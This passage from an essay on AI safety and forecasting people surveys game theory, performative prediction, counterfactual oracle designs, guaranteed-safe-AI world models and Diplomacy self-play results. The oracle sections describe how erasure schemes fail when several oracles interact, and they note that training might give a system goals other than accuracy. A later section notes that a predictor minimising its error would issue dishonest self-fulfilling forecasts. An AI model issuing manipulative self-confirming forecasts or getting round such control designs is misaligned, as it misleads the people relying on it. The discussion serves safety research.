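Suppose A predicts from the record that B will show tails tomorrow, and so plans to show tails too. If B is also a good predictor, B will foresee this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only when the two options are exactly equal in value. Say B predicts from the record that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B gains by showing tails if A shows heads, and by showing heads if A shows tails. The options are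 equal only if B values the first gain at exactly 0.873/0.127, or about 6.87, times the second. B could have seen only finitely many records by tomorrow, so only finitely many ratios would make B indifferent. If the ratio of B's gains could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the chance that it matches one of these is zero.

This simple version assumes that the players think only about the next day. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who care about the future, under the following conditions:

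- Two players have a finite number of actions, and one's gain is the other's loss, apart from small differences. In every equilibrium of the game without those differences, each action has some chance of being chosen.
- The small differences come from a single random draw from a continuous range before play begins. Each player knows the distribution but sees only their own payoffs.
- They play the same game for ever, see all past actions, and give future payoffs less weight than present ones.
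- Both are perfectly rational, and base their predictions only on the actions they have observed.

If the random differences are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the gap between the probabilities they predict and those the opponent actually uses shrinks to zero on average. This does not require guessing which side of the penny will show. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the predicted and actual probabilities differ substantially "a positive fraction of the time".

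The theorem could apply to two competing firms that each train a predictor only on the other's past moves. If it does, at least one of the predictors will keep getting the rival firm wrong, even though each firm can still make its own decisions freely. Better learning methods won't solve this, because the result holds for any learning rule.

Prediction may still be possible outside the theorem's conditions. A predictor can use information other than past actions, such as a rival's published accounts, which reveal something about its costs. Real managers are also less exact than the theorem requires. One who doesn't care about a difference of a hundredth of a penny may toss a coin to decide, and others can then predict the odds. The theorem also concerns only predictions by the players. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still see regularities in the players' average behaviour,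 and with some simple learning rules the long-run frequencies approach an equilibrium. An industry analyst might therefore correctly say that a firm holds a surprise sale in about one month out of four, even if its rival can never tell when a sale has become more likely.

Many commercial decisions are also unlike matching pennies. In the pricing example, the two firms have an equilibrium in which each charges $4, so neither has to randomise. Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game if the random differences follow a normal distribution, but in that case they prove only that the failure has a positive probability, which might be tiny.

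### Being told that an AI has made a prediction

Knowing that a predictor exists can change what people do even if they never learn its prediction. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants read in the instructions that the contents were already fixed and that their choice could not change them. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. The task is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

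In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled Box B instead. The gap was larger in a second study of 601 people, where 45 per cent gave up the dollar after reading about an AI and 42 per cent after a short chat with one, compared with 15.3 per cent with a random device. No AI made predictions in any of the studies, and Naito and Shirado deliberately gave no information about how accurate the system was.

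They explain the result as a shift towards evidential reasoning, in which people treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI has predicted. This can make it reasonable to take one box if the AI is accurate enough. If it is right with probability *a*, the average payments are

3*a* for Box B alone, and 1 + 3(1 − *a*) for both boxes.

Box B alone pays more only when *a* is above two-thirds. But participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and at that level Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. People who took one box did not rate the AI significantly more accurate than people who took both. So taking one box was probably a mistake for many of them even by evidential standards, although anyone who put the accuracy above two-thirds had a consistent reason to do it. That 26 per cent gave up a dollar when a random wheel replaced the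 AI also suggests that some people misunderstood the task or didn't think about it for long.

The effect also appeared when the predictor was human. In a third study, which used short written scenarios about a job interview, a phone coupon and a freelance task, participants chose the equivalent of taking one box 26.7 per cent of the time when an AI made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert did, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction.

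In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and learned the prediction after each. For one group, the AI always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the last round, 30.6 per cent of this group still took only Box B and got nothing. Across both groups, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their behaviour to fit them. Someone who looked only at the results could have concluded that the AI was getting better.

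These experiments support the second step of the argument against the exogenous-input design. A firm's customers might behave differently once they know that an AI is forecasting them, and a predictor trained on earlier records would miss this. The evidence is limited, however, because the participants were playing for a few dollars and the payments gave them a reason to think about the prediction. A shopper usually has no such reason, and a rival firm would have far more at stake and more time to think.

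### Forecasts that people read

A firm can keep its forecasts private, but a central bank or a polling company usually publishes them. Readers may then act in ways that make a forecast false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election polls showed that a public forecast can still be correct even when people react to it.

Suppose a candidate would win 70 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A good forecast makes her supporters complacent, and some of them stay at home:

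share of the vote = 0.70 − 0.25 × forecast

If the pollster publishes the private prediction of 70 per cent, the candidate gets 52.5 per cent. If the pollster publishes 52.5 per cent instead, her supporters worry a little more and she gets about 56.9. Publishing a forecast *f* produces a result of 0.70 − 0.25*f*, so the forecast comes true when *f* = 0.70 − 0.25*f*, which gives *f* = 0.70/1.25 = 0.56. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

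A forecast of this kind exists whenever the result lies within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If the forecast is 0 per cent, the result can't be lower, and if the forecast is 100 per cent, the result can't be higher. Because the result changes without jumps, it must equal the forecast at some value from 0 to 100. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

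Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the candidate's supporters gave the forecast only half as much weight, the correct figure would be about 62 per cent, and publishing 56 per cent would produce a result of 63 per cent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer setting, a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, and found that a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

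A pollster who didn't know the formula could find the correct forecast by trial and error, given enough polls. Publishing each new result as the next forecast gives 70, 52.5, 56.9, 55.8 and so on, with the error shrinking to a quarter of its size each time. This works because voters respond mildly. If every extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.2 points, each revision would overshoot by more than the last, even though a correct forecast would still exist.

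Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all the depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe a forecast that it will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Since both forecasts would be accurate once published, the predictor can't use accuracy to choose between them, and whoever picks the forecast decides what happens to the bank.

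### Stable and optimal forecasts

Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Perdomo and several colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which separates two kinds of success. Write L(*f*, *g*) for the average error that forecast *g* would have in the world that results from publishing forecast *f*. Then

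- *f* is *stable* if L(*f*, *f*) ≤ L(*f*, *g*) for every *g*. Given how people have responded to *f*, no other forecast would have been more accurate.
- *f* is *optimal* if L(*f*, *f*) ≤ L(*g*, *g*) for every *g*. No other forecast would have been more accurate once people had responded to it.

The two can be very different. Return to the firm that wants its charging plug to become the standard, and suppose manufacturers follow the forecasts, so that

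chance of becoming the standard = 0.1 + 0.8 × forecast

Measuring error by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the plug becomes the standard, 0 if it doesn't) gives:

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Average squared error | Best forecast in that world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 90% |

Only a forecast of 50 per cent is stable, and it has the largest error of any forecast. A predictor that aimed only to minimise its error would announce either certain success or certain failure, because both make the outcome easier to predict. Both forecasts are slightly dishonest. The predictor's error would be the same with either one, although the firm certainly cares which is announced.

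Perdomo proved in 2025 that, in general, a forecast can pass every test of whether predicted probabilities match actual ones and still have the largest possible error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable forecast does not account for how people respond and can be worse than the optimal one by any amount.

The stable forecast nevertheless looks better for safety. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point, so it is honest. It suggests that a predictor could be safer if it finds a fixed point without choosing among fixed points to serve a goal. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stable forecasts are also easier to find and certify, and the main methods only require retraining the predictor on new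 results, much as the pollster did.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) connects both ideas to game theory. An optimal forecaster is like the firm that publishes its price with the rival's response in mind, while a stable forecaster is in equilibrium with its readers. The paper proves that finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

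A stable forecast may not exist if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common when somebody acts on a forecast only if it passes a threshold. Suppose a motorway authority opens an extra lane whenever the forecast delay is 30 minutes or more, and the lane cuts the delay from 40 minutes to 10. A forecast of 30 or more then leads to a delay of 10, and a lower forecast leads to a delay of 40, so no forecast comes true.

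Perdomo's 2025 paper offers a partial solution, which is to let the forecaster randomise. If the authority receives a forecast of 29.9 minutes on two days out of three and 30.1 on the third, the average delay is 30 minutes and the average forecast is almost exactly the same. Perdomo proves that forecasts with this kind of accuracy can always be found efficiently, however abruptly people respond, provided that the outcome lies within fixed limits and the forecast doesn't change the facts the forecaster relies on. But each day's forecast is still wrong, because a driver who hears 29.9 will wait 40 minutes and one who hears 30.1 will wait 10.

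### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A predictor can avoid fixed points altogether by answering a different question. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), the question is what would happen if nobody read the answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device then decides whether to hide it. Hiding an answer is an "erasure", and it happens rarely.
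2. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is I × S(*F*, *o*), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the actual outcome, *o* is the answer and S is a proper score such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. It does best by reporting the average outcome given an erasure. Because it can't tell in advance which answers the device will hide, it has to give its best answer every time.

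Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast was partly self-confirming:

actual profit = 0.7 × profit if unread + 0.6 × forecast

For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the oracle learned to answer 6. Once investors and customers read this, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers, but its published answers were always too low by the same proportion. An oracle designed to predict correctly when its answers were published would have answered 10.5, the fixed point.

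The candidate's pollster would likewise get 70 per cent from a counterfactual oracle, and she would then win 52.5 per cent. The design is therefore good for warnings but poor for published forecasts that are meant to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want answers that turn out false because somebody acted on them. It describes a variant that erases answers only in the AI's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real ones.

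A counterfactual oracle assumes that nobody will read its answer and predicts everything else on that basis. The exogenous-input design handles the user's decision in the same way, by taking it as given. Assuming that the answer goes unread is legitimate because the people who run the oracle can make it true. They still need to enter their own decision separately, because otherwise the oracle has to predict what they would decide without having read a forecast.

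Hiding the oracle's answer also doesn't hide that the firm uses an oracle. A rival that tries to predict the firm's actions will keep trying, so the oracle must still model the rival and what the rival believes about the firm.

Training takes many questions, because the oracle learns only from those whose answers are hidden. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, a thousand training examples require a hundred thousand questions. Someone also has to make sure that each question with a hidden answer gets a real outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* disputes their claim that the design is safe. One of its objections is that training might produce a system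 that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question, even if the reward is set up correctly.

### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that, after an erasure, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then depend on what people do after reading the second oracle's answer. This weakness in the design matters a good deal in competition, because rivals are likely to have oracles too.

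Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but knows that people will read the other's. The numbers from the company experiment show what follows. If the first oracle's answer is hidden, profit still depends on the second's, so the best answers satisfy

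*o*₁ = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*₂ and *o*₂ = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*₁

Both equations hold only when each oracle answers 10.5. This is the self-confirming forecast the erasures were meant to prevent, and it arises even though neither oracle has any incentive to manipulate anyone.

One remedy is to hide all the answers at the same time. A commenter on the post about online supervised learning pointed out that the owners would have to coordinate and use the same random numbers, which competitors may not want to do. Even a single owner might spoil the training by rephrasing a question whose answer was hidden. Rubi and Johannes consider asking about a world in which oracles can't exist. They say that nobody knows how to train a system for this, and that such a world might differ too much from the real one for the answers to be useful.

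Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggested measuring how far a forecast influences events by comparing a prediction that assumes an erasure with one that doesn't. With a single oracle, the company's forecasts would be 6 and 10.5, a clear warning of influence. With two oracles that answer independently, the company's forecast would be 10.5 with or without the assumed erasure. The test would show no influence, although the two oracles' forecasts together had raised the company's profit by 4.5.

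## Ranges, worst cases and ideal reasoners in place of predicted people

Third parties are so hard to forecast that a user may prefer not to try. The user could ask what would happen for each thing third parties might do, look for a decision that turns out acceptably whatever they do, or calculate what they would choose if they reasoned perfectly. All three methods keep detailed knowledge of people out of the predictor, which was the purpose of the exogenous-input design.

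### Listing every case

Suppose the success of a firm's launch abroad depends on ten other parties: a rival, a regulator and eight large retailers. If each has three options, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A predictor that took one second per combination could forecast how the launch would go under all of them in about 16 hours, without predicting which one will happen. The COVID-19 hub did this on a small scale, with four scenarios a round.

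The firm can use the list directly if one option is best in every combination, but usually none is. Suppose the launch earns £1 million unless the rival cuts its price, in which case it loses £1.5 million, while waiting earns nothing. The rival cuts its price in a third of the combinations. If the firm counts every combination equally, launching earns an average of about £167,000. But counting them equally amounts to forecasting a one-in-three chance of a price cut, which nobody has justified. Launching pays only if the chance is below 40 per cent, so someone still has to predict the rival's behaviour without the AI.

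The list has still helped, because it shows that nine of the ten decisions don't matter and that the firm needs only a rough idea of the tenth. A manager can supply that idea without putting a model of the rival into the predictor. But the manager may forecast less accurately than the predictor would have, given how well AI systems now forecast human affairs. The list also covers only the options somebody thought of. If the rival responds by buying the firm's main supplier, none of the 59,049 forecasts applies.

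### Proving safety for every behaviour in a set

The firm could avoid weighting the cases by asking only whether a plan is acceptable in all of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems that must meet high standards of safety. In this approach, a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

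People are a problem for the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want human experts to be able to check it, but they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate. Such a model, they point out, would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest keeping the model understandable by using *nondeterminism*, a term from computer science that does not mean randomness here. The world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person and doesn't say how likely each one is. The verifier then has to prove that

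P(violation if people behave as in *h*) ≤ *r* for every *h* in *H*

where *H* is the set of all combinations of behaviour and *r* is the highest acceptable risk. Chance still matters within each combination, because a sensor might fail, for example. But the verifier can't excuse a dangerous combination on the grounds that it is unlikely.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when a worker is within a metre of it. Two workers are nearby, and each may stop, walk on or turn back, which gives nine combinations. A robot that relies on the workers to stop doesn't meet the requirement, even if they stop 999 times in 1,000. A robot does meet it if it always halts before anyone walking at up to 3 metres a second could get within a metre. The argument for this covers every path the workers could take at up to that speed, so the verifier doesn't have to check the paths one by one.

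"People walk no faster than 3 metres a second" is also a model of human behaviour, but it would be almost useless for manipulating anybody. It is hard to choose the set of behaviours that a safety proof should cover. If the set is too small, it leaves out things people actually do, such as running. If it is too large, safety may be impossible to prove, because no car can be safe on a road where any pedestrian might jump in front of it at any moment.

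The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the rest of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, that is about 37 per cent. One of their examples, a self-driving car, therefore includes monitors that check the model's assumptions as the car drives and switch to a backup system if an assumption fails. The same example calls for models of people's preferences and objectives, and expects the models in general to be probabilistic. So even supporters of the approach don't intend to replace every prediction about people with a set.

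The 2025 theorems of Bellot and colleagues in effect show how to build such a set for an AI agent, by including every choice that its past behaviour does not rule out. In their medical example, neither treatment could be ruled out, so a verifier would have to prove that the outcome is acceptable whichever treatment is chosen. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since moved towards predicting people directly in his work on Scientist AI.

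### Planning for the worst case

A verifier checks a plan that somebody has already chosen. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, survey methods for choosing the plan when the planner knows only a range for each probability. The usual aim is to find the plan with the best worst case:

max over plans π of [ min over models *M* of (average return from π if *M* is true) ]

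It is as if an opponent looked at the plan and then picked the most damaging probabilities within the ranges.

The ranges can give tighter bounds together than separately. Suppose the probability that a customer renews a contract is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the probability that they leave instead is between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst case for renewal is 0.6, not 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to one and the chance of leaving is at most 0.4.

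According to Badings and colleagues, a computer can solve simple problems of this kind efficiently if the ranges have a convenient shape and the probabilities in each situation are independent of those in the others. The second condition often fails when the probabilities describe people. Suppose a firm plans to raise its price in spring and cut it in autumn. Customers who care a lot about price hurt the firm in spring and help it in autumn. A planner that treats the seasons as independent will assume that customers care a lot in spring and hardly at all in autumn, although they are the same customers. The resulting plan is safe but may be far too cautious.

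### What caution costs in the pricing example

In the earlier example of two firms that set prices, A earns *a*(12 − 2*a* + *b*) if it charges *a* and B charges *b*. A's revenue rises with B's price, so the worst case for A is the lowest price B might charge. If A assumes only that B's price is not negative, it should charge $3, which guarantees $18.

A can do much better by assuming that B wants revenue and understands its own customers. If A charges *a*, B's best response is 3 + *a*/4. This is never below $3, so B would gain by raising any lower price, whatever A charges. A can therefore treat $3 as the worst case and charge $3.75, which guarantees it 3.75 × (12 − 7.50 + 3), or about $28.13. If B sees this price and responds optimally with $3.94, A earns $31.64, only 36 cents less than the $32 it earns when both firms charge the equilibrium price of $4.

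Further assumptions about how B reasons raise the guarantee further, provided that the firms choose at the same time:

| What A assumes about B | Lowest price B would charge | A's cautious price | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that prices aren't negative | $0 | $3.00 | $18.00 |
| B wants revenue | $3.00 | $3.75 | $28.13 |
| B also knows that A wants revenue | $3.75 | $3.94 | $31.01 |
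| B also knows that A knows that B wants revenue | $3.94 | $3.98 | $31.75 |

As the assumptions continue without end, B's lowest price and A's cautious price both approach $4, and the guarantee approaches $32. In this example, equilibrium is therefore the limit of a series of increasingly demanding models of people. Most of the benefit comes from the first and simplest assumption, so a predictor can get most of it with little knowledge of people.

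That first assumption would be wrong if B's owners wanted to drive A out of business. If they charged $1, A would earn only $20.63 at its cautious price. The guarantee also fails if A misjudges B's customers. If they are twice as sensitive to B's price as A believes, B's best response to $3.75 is $1.97, and A earns $24.26. A would have to treat $1.50 as the worst case, which lowers the guarantee to $22.78.

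### Ranges learned from data

A user could learn a range from what people have done instead of reasoning about what B wants. If sales after a price increase fell by between 2 and 9 per cent in 95 cases out of 100, the firm can plan for a fall of 9 per cent and accept a small risk of something worse. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) shows why this fails when the acceptable risk is very low.

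Cheng and colleagues studied methods that let a self-driving car predict a region in which another car will stay, except with some small probability δ. Published work had used values of δ no lower than 0.001. A car that plans ten seconds ahead with a 0.001 risk of a safety violation each time can expect one about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue for a δ below 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁸, the car can expect one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving. They put the risk for human drivers below 10⁻⁷.

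They tested the methods on recordings that drones had made of traffic on German motorways, under conditions that favoured the methods. Each test case had close matches in the training data, and the model knew which lane the driver was heading for. Even so, the results were poor at low risk levels:

- *Bell curves.* Many methods assume that drivers' deviations from their expected path follow a normal distribution. This was reasonable for a δ of 0.01 or more but highly inaccurate below that. Combining up to four such curves did not help.
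- *Ranges without an assumed shape.* Another method finds the smallest region that contains the required share of past paths. It worked better than the bell curve for a δ above 0.1 but soon became unreliable at lower values, because hardly any recorded paths lay outside the region.

More data helps only slowly. Cheng and colleagues found that the data needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, which agrees with a general lower bound from learning theory. They estimate that a method would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving at δ = 10⁻⁸. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

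An accurate region might not be useful either. Drivers very occasionally swerve out of their lane, so a region meant to fail with a probability of only about 10⁻⁷ has to extend into the neighbouring lanes. A car that kept out of that region could hardly drive alongside anyone.

Engineers often achieve very low risks by combining parts that fail independently. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 cases will both miss it once in 100 million, if their failures are unrelated. Cheng and colleagues say this works for sensors but not for predictions of people. Every model trained on normal driving will fail to predict a driver who swerves without warning.

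These results matter less for commercial decisions, because a firm can usually accept much higher risks. Five years of weekly sales contain about 13 weeks worse than the firm's one-in-20 level, which is enough for a rough estimate, but probably none worse than its one-in-1,000 level. A firm that would go bankrupt in such a week therefore cannot learn from its own records how bad the week would be.

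Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing part of the learned range with rules that people follow when they interact. For instance, a driver will not pretend to let another car merge and then speed up to hit it. A car could plan assuming that others follow such rules, provided it follows them too. This makes the set of behaviours smaller and easier to understand, as "B wants revenue" did for the price. However, if one driver in 10 million breaks the rule, a guarantee at 10⁻⁸ may still be false, and measuring how many do would again take an enormous amount of data.

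### Opponents who reason perfectly

A designer can calculate what a perfect reasoner would do without any data about people. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this calculation also gives a guarantee that holds against imperfect opponents.

The contest between Holmes and Moriarty is a game of this kind. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5, he averages 40 whatever Holmes does, so he doesn't need a theory of Holmes's character. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the one that hurts the player most. A player who has chosen the strategy with the best worst case has therefore already allowed for a perfect opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can't make the result any worse.

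The same reasoning explains a series of successes in games. A program can learn by *self-play*, improving gradually as it plays against copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that well-designed self-play in a two-player zero-sum game converges to an equilibrium strategy, which in a balanced game does not lose on average against any opponent. Computer scientists had essentially solved a simple form of two-player poker by 2015, and a program called Libratus beat top professionals at a more complex form in 2017.

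Even in these games, a player who relies on the guarantee does not take full advantage of an opponent's weaknesses. If Holmes always got off at Canterbury, Moriarty would still average 40 with his equilibrium strategy. He could score 100 by waiting at Canterbury, but he would have to predict that Holmes would get off there.

The guarantee also applies only to an exact equilibrium, and programs for large games can only approximate one. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. It scored 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players. They then trained a second program solely to beat DORA, and it won about 90 per cent of the time. Good results against people are therefore weak evidence of safety against a rival that can study the system closely.

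Most of the user's questions are not about zero-sum games. In the pricing example, A earns $32 at the equilibrium price of $4 only if B also charges $4. If B mistakenly charges $3, both are worse off, and A earns $28, slightly less than its cautious price would have guaranteed.

### Several players and shared interests

Where people have to cooperate, there is often more than one equilibrium. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and a perfect reasoner who has never seen the country cannot work out which side they use. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of two programs that learned to communicate only with each other, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

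Researchers have tested the problem thoroughly with the full game of Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. They write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army can attack on its own or support another player's attack, so players need temporary allies, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

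The 2021 study also trained a version of DORA for this game without any records of human play. At each turn, one neural network generated plausible moves for every player and another estimated how good the resulting positions were. The program added some promising variations, calculated an approximate equilibrium among all these moves, and played it. Both networks then learned from the result.

Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another. They compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, and with a program that used much the same learning method as DORA but started from human games. A program as good as the other six would score about 14.3 per cent:

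| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, trained a second time | 7.5% |
| DORA, trained a second time | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly among six DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weak player. But it had learned to play with partners that share its conventions. A supporting move is useless unless it exactly matches the attack it supports, so a player who expects the wrong convention wastes moves that would have been excellent with other partners. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did badly together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the game probably has many equilibria, some very different from the way people play.

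A user's instruction to "assume everyone reasons perfectly" may be incomplete, because the predictor still has to pick one of the equilibria. Without information about people, it may pick one that nobody uses.

### Adding some people back

The 2022 study kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people's moves. Their new program, Diplodocus, then assumed that each player tries to maximise

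expected score − λ × (distance from the imitated human play)

The higher a player's λ, the more closely it sticks to human habits rather than playing to win. Diplodocus modelled the others as a mixture of high-λ and low-λ players, and itself played with a low λ.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, six people and one program played in each game. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was.

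| Program | Model of the other players | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Skilled players who stay fairly close to human habits | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but some of them barely follow human habits | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Direct imitations of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that they are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The gap between DORA and the two Diplodocus programs is much clearer. All three programs that did well contained a human model, while DORA, which assumed the other players were perfect reasoners like itself, ranked well below the middle.

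An AI can play well with people without playing like them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Zijlstra, an expert player, noticed Diplodocus playing Germany, traditionally a land power, as a mainly naval one early in the game. It could predict conventional human play well enough to benefit from departing from it.

More recent Diplomacy programs have not removed the need for human models. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model that beat Cicero, an earlier program, at the no-press game with an estimated 1.5 per cent of the training data Cicero used. But they used a program that imitates people to generate the data and anchor the model's strategy, and they tested the model against other programs. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found that ordinary language models can play the full game, including negotiation, without special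 training. These models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they are hardly free of human models, though *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that they can negotiate rather differently from people.

The problem is just as serious when players share the same goal. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best self-play programs average 24.61 points out of 25 with copies of themselves, but that such programs tend to do badly with unfamiliar partners. It describes smooth coordination with people as an open challenge.

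Human data is not always necessary in simpler games. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a program trained with a variety of imperfect simulated partners to play *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare and deliver meals together. It then worked well with 40 people, adapting to different players and getting in their way less often, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs. *Overcooked* allows far fewer conventions than a seven-player war game, so a varied set of partners can cover most of them.

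The amount of human data can also be surprisingly small. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a reward for reaching their destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. They note that such a reward doesn't stop a car from driving backwards or on the wrong side. They then put each car among recordings of real traffic and counted the crashes that were its fault. A car trained only by self-play caused a crash in 2.1 per cent of the test scenes. When they also trained the car to keep its driving close to that in 30 minutes of human recordings, the figure fell to 0.7 per cent, though the car left the road slightly more often. With three hours of recordings, the crash figure was 0.6 per cent.

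The recorded cars could not react to the car being tested, so these figures are only a rough guide to real traffic. A fault in 0.6 per cent of nine-second scenes is also far above the level of risk that Cheng and colleagues allow. Half an hour of driving seems enough to show a system which conventions people follow, but it can't show how often they break them.

An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, learned to drive naturally without any recordings, but according to Cornelisse and colleagues, its designers had to tune nine parts of the reward. In effect, they supplied knowledge of human driving by hand, as the firm did when it weighted its 59,049 cases.

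### Choosing between options

A user who needs to know only which of two options is better can sometimes rely on a range for the other person's behaviour. Suppose A will set its price in secret, is choosing between $4 and $6, and believes that B will charge between $3 and $5. A will earn $28 to $36 at the lower price and $18 to $30 at the higher one. A doesn't need a better forecast of B, even though these ranges overlap. B can't see A's price, so B will charge the same whichever price A picks, and A earns more by charging $4 whenever B charges less than $8.

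This no longer works if B sees A's price first. B might then charge $3 in response to $4 and $5 in response to $6. A would earn $28 at $4 and $30 at $6, so the higher price would be better. The same problem affects the list of 59,049 cases. If the ten parties can see whether the firm has launched, launching can beat waiting in every combination and still be the worse choice, because the launch may change which combination occurs.

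Choosing the option with the best worst case avoids that mistake but can lead to another. If B charges $3, A earns $28.13 at a price of $3.75 and $27.55 at a price of $4.29, so a cautious A would choose $3.75. But if B responds optimally, A's best public price is $4.29, which earns A 50 cents more than a price of $3.75 would. Assuming an ideal reasoner therefore leads to a better choice here than assuming the worst case, as long as B does respond.

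Neither method helps a manufacturer choose between two charging plugs when every firm wants to use the same one as the others. Both plugs have the same worst case, in which the other firms choose differently, and every firm using the same plug is an equilibrium, whichever plug it is. The manufacturer needs evidence of which plug the others expect to win, and asking a few of them might be enough.

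## What safety remains if everyone but the user is modelled

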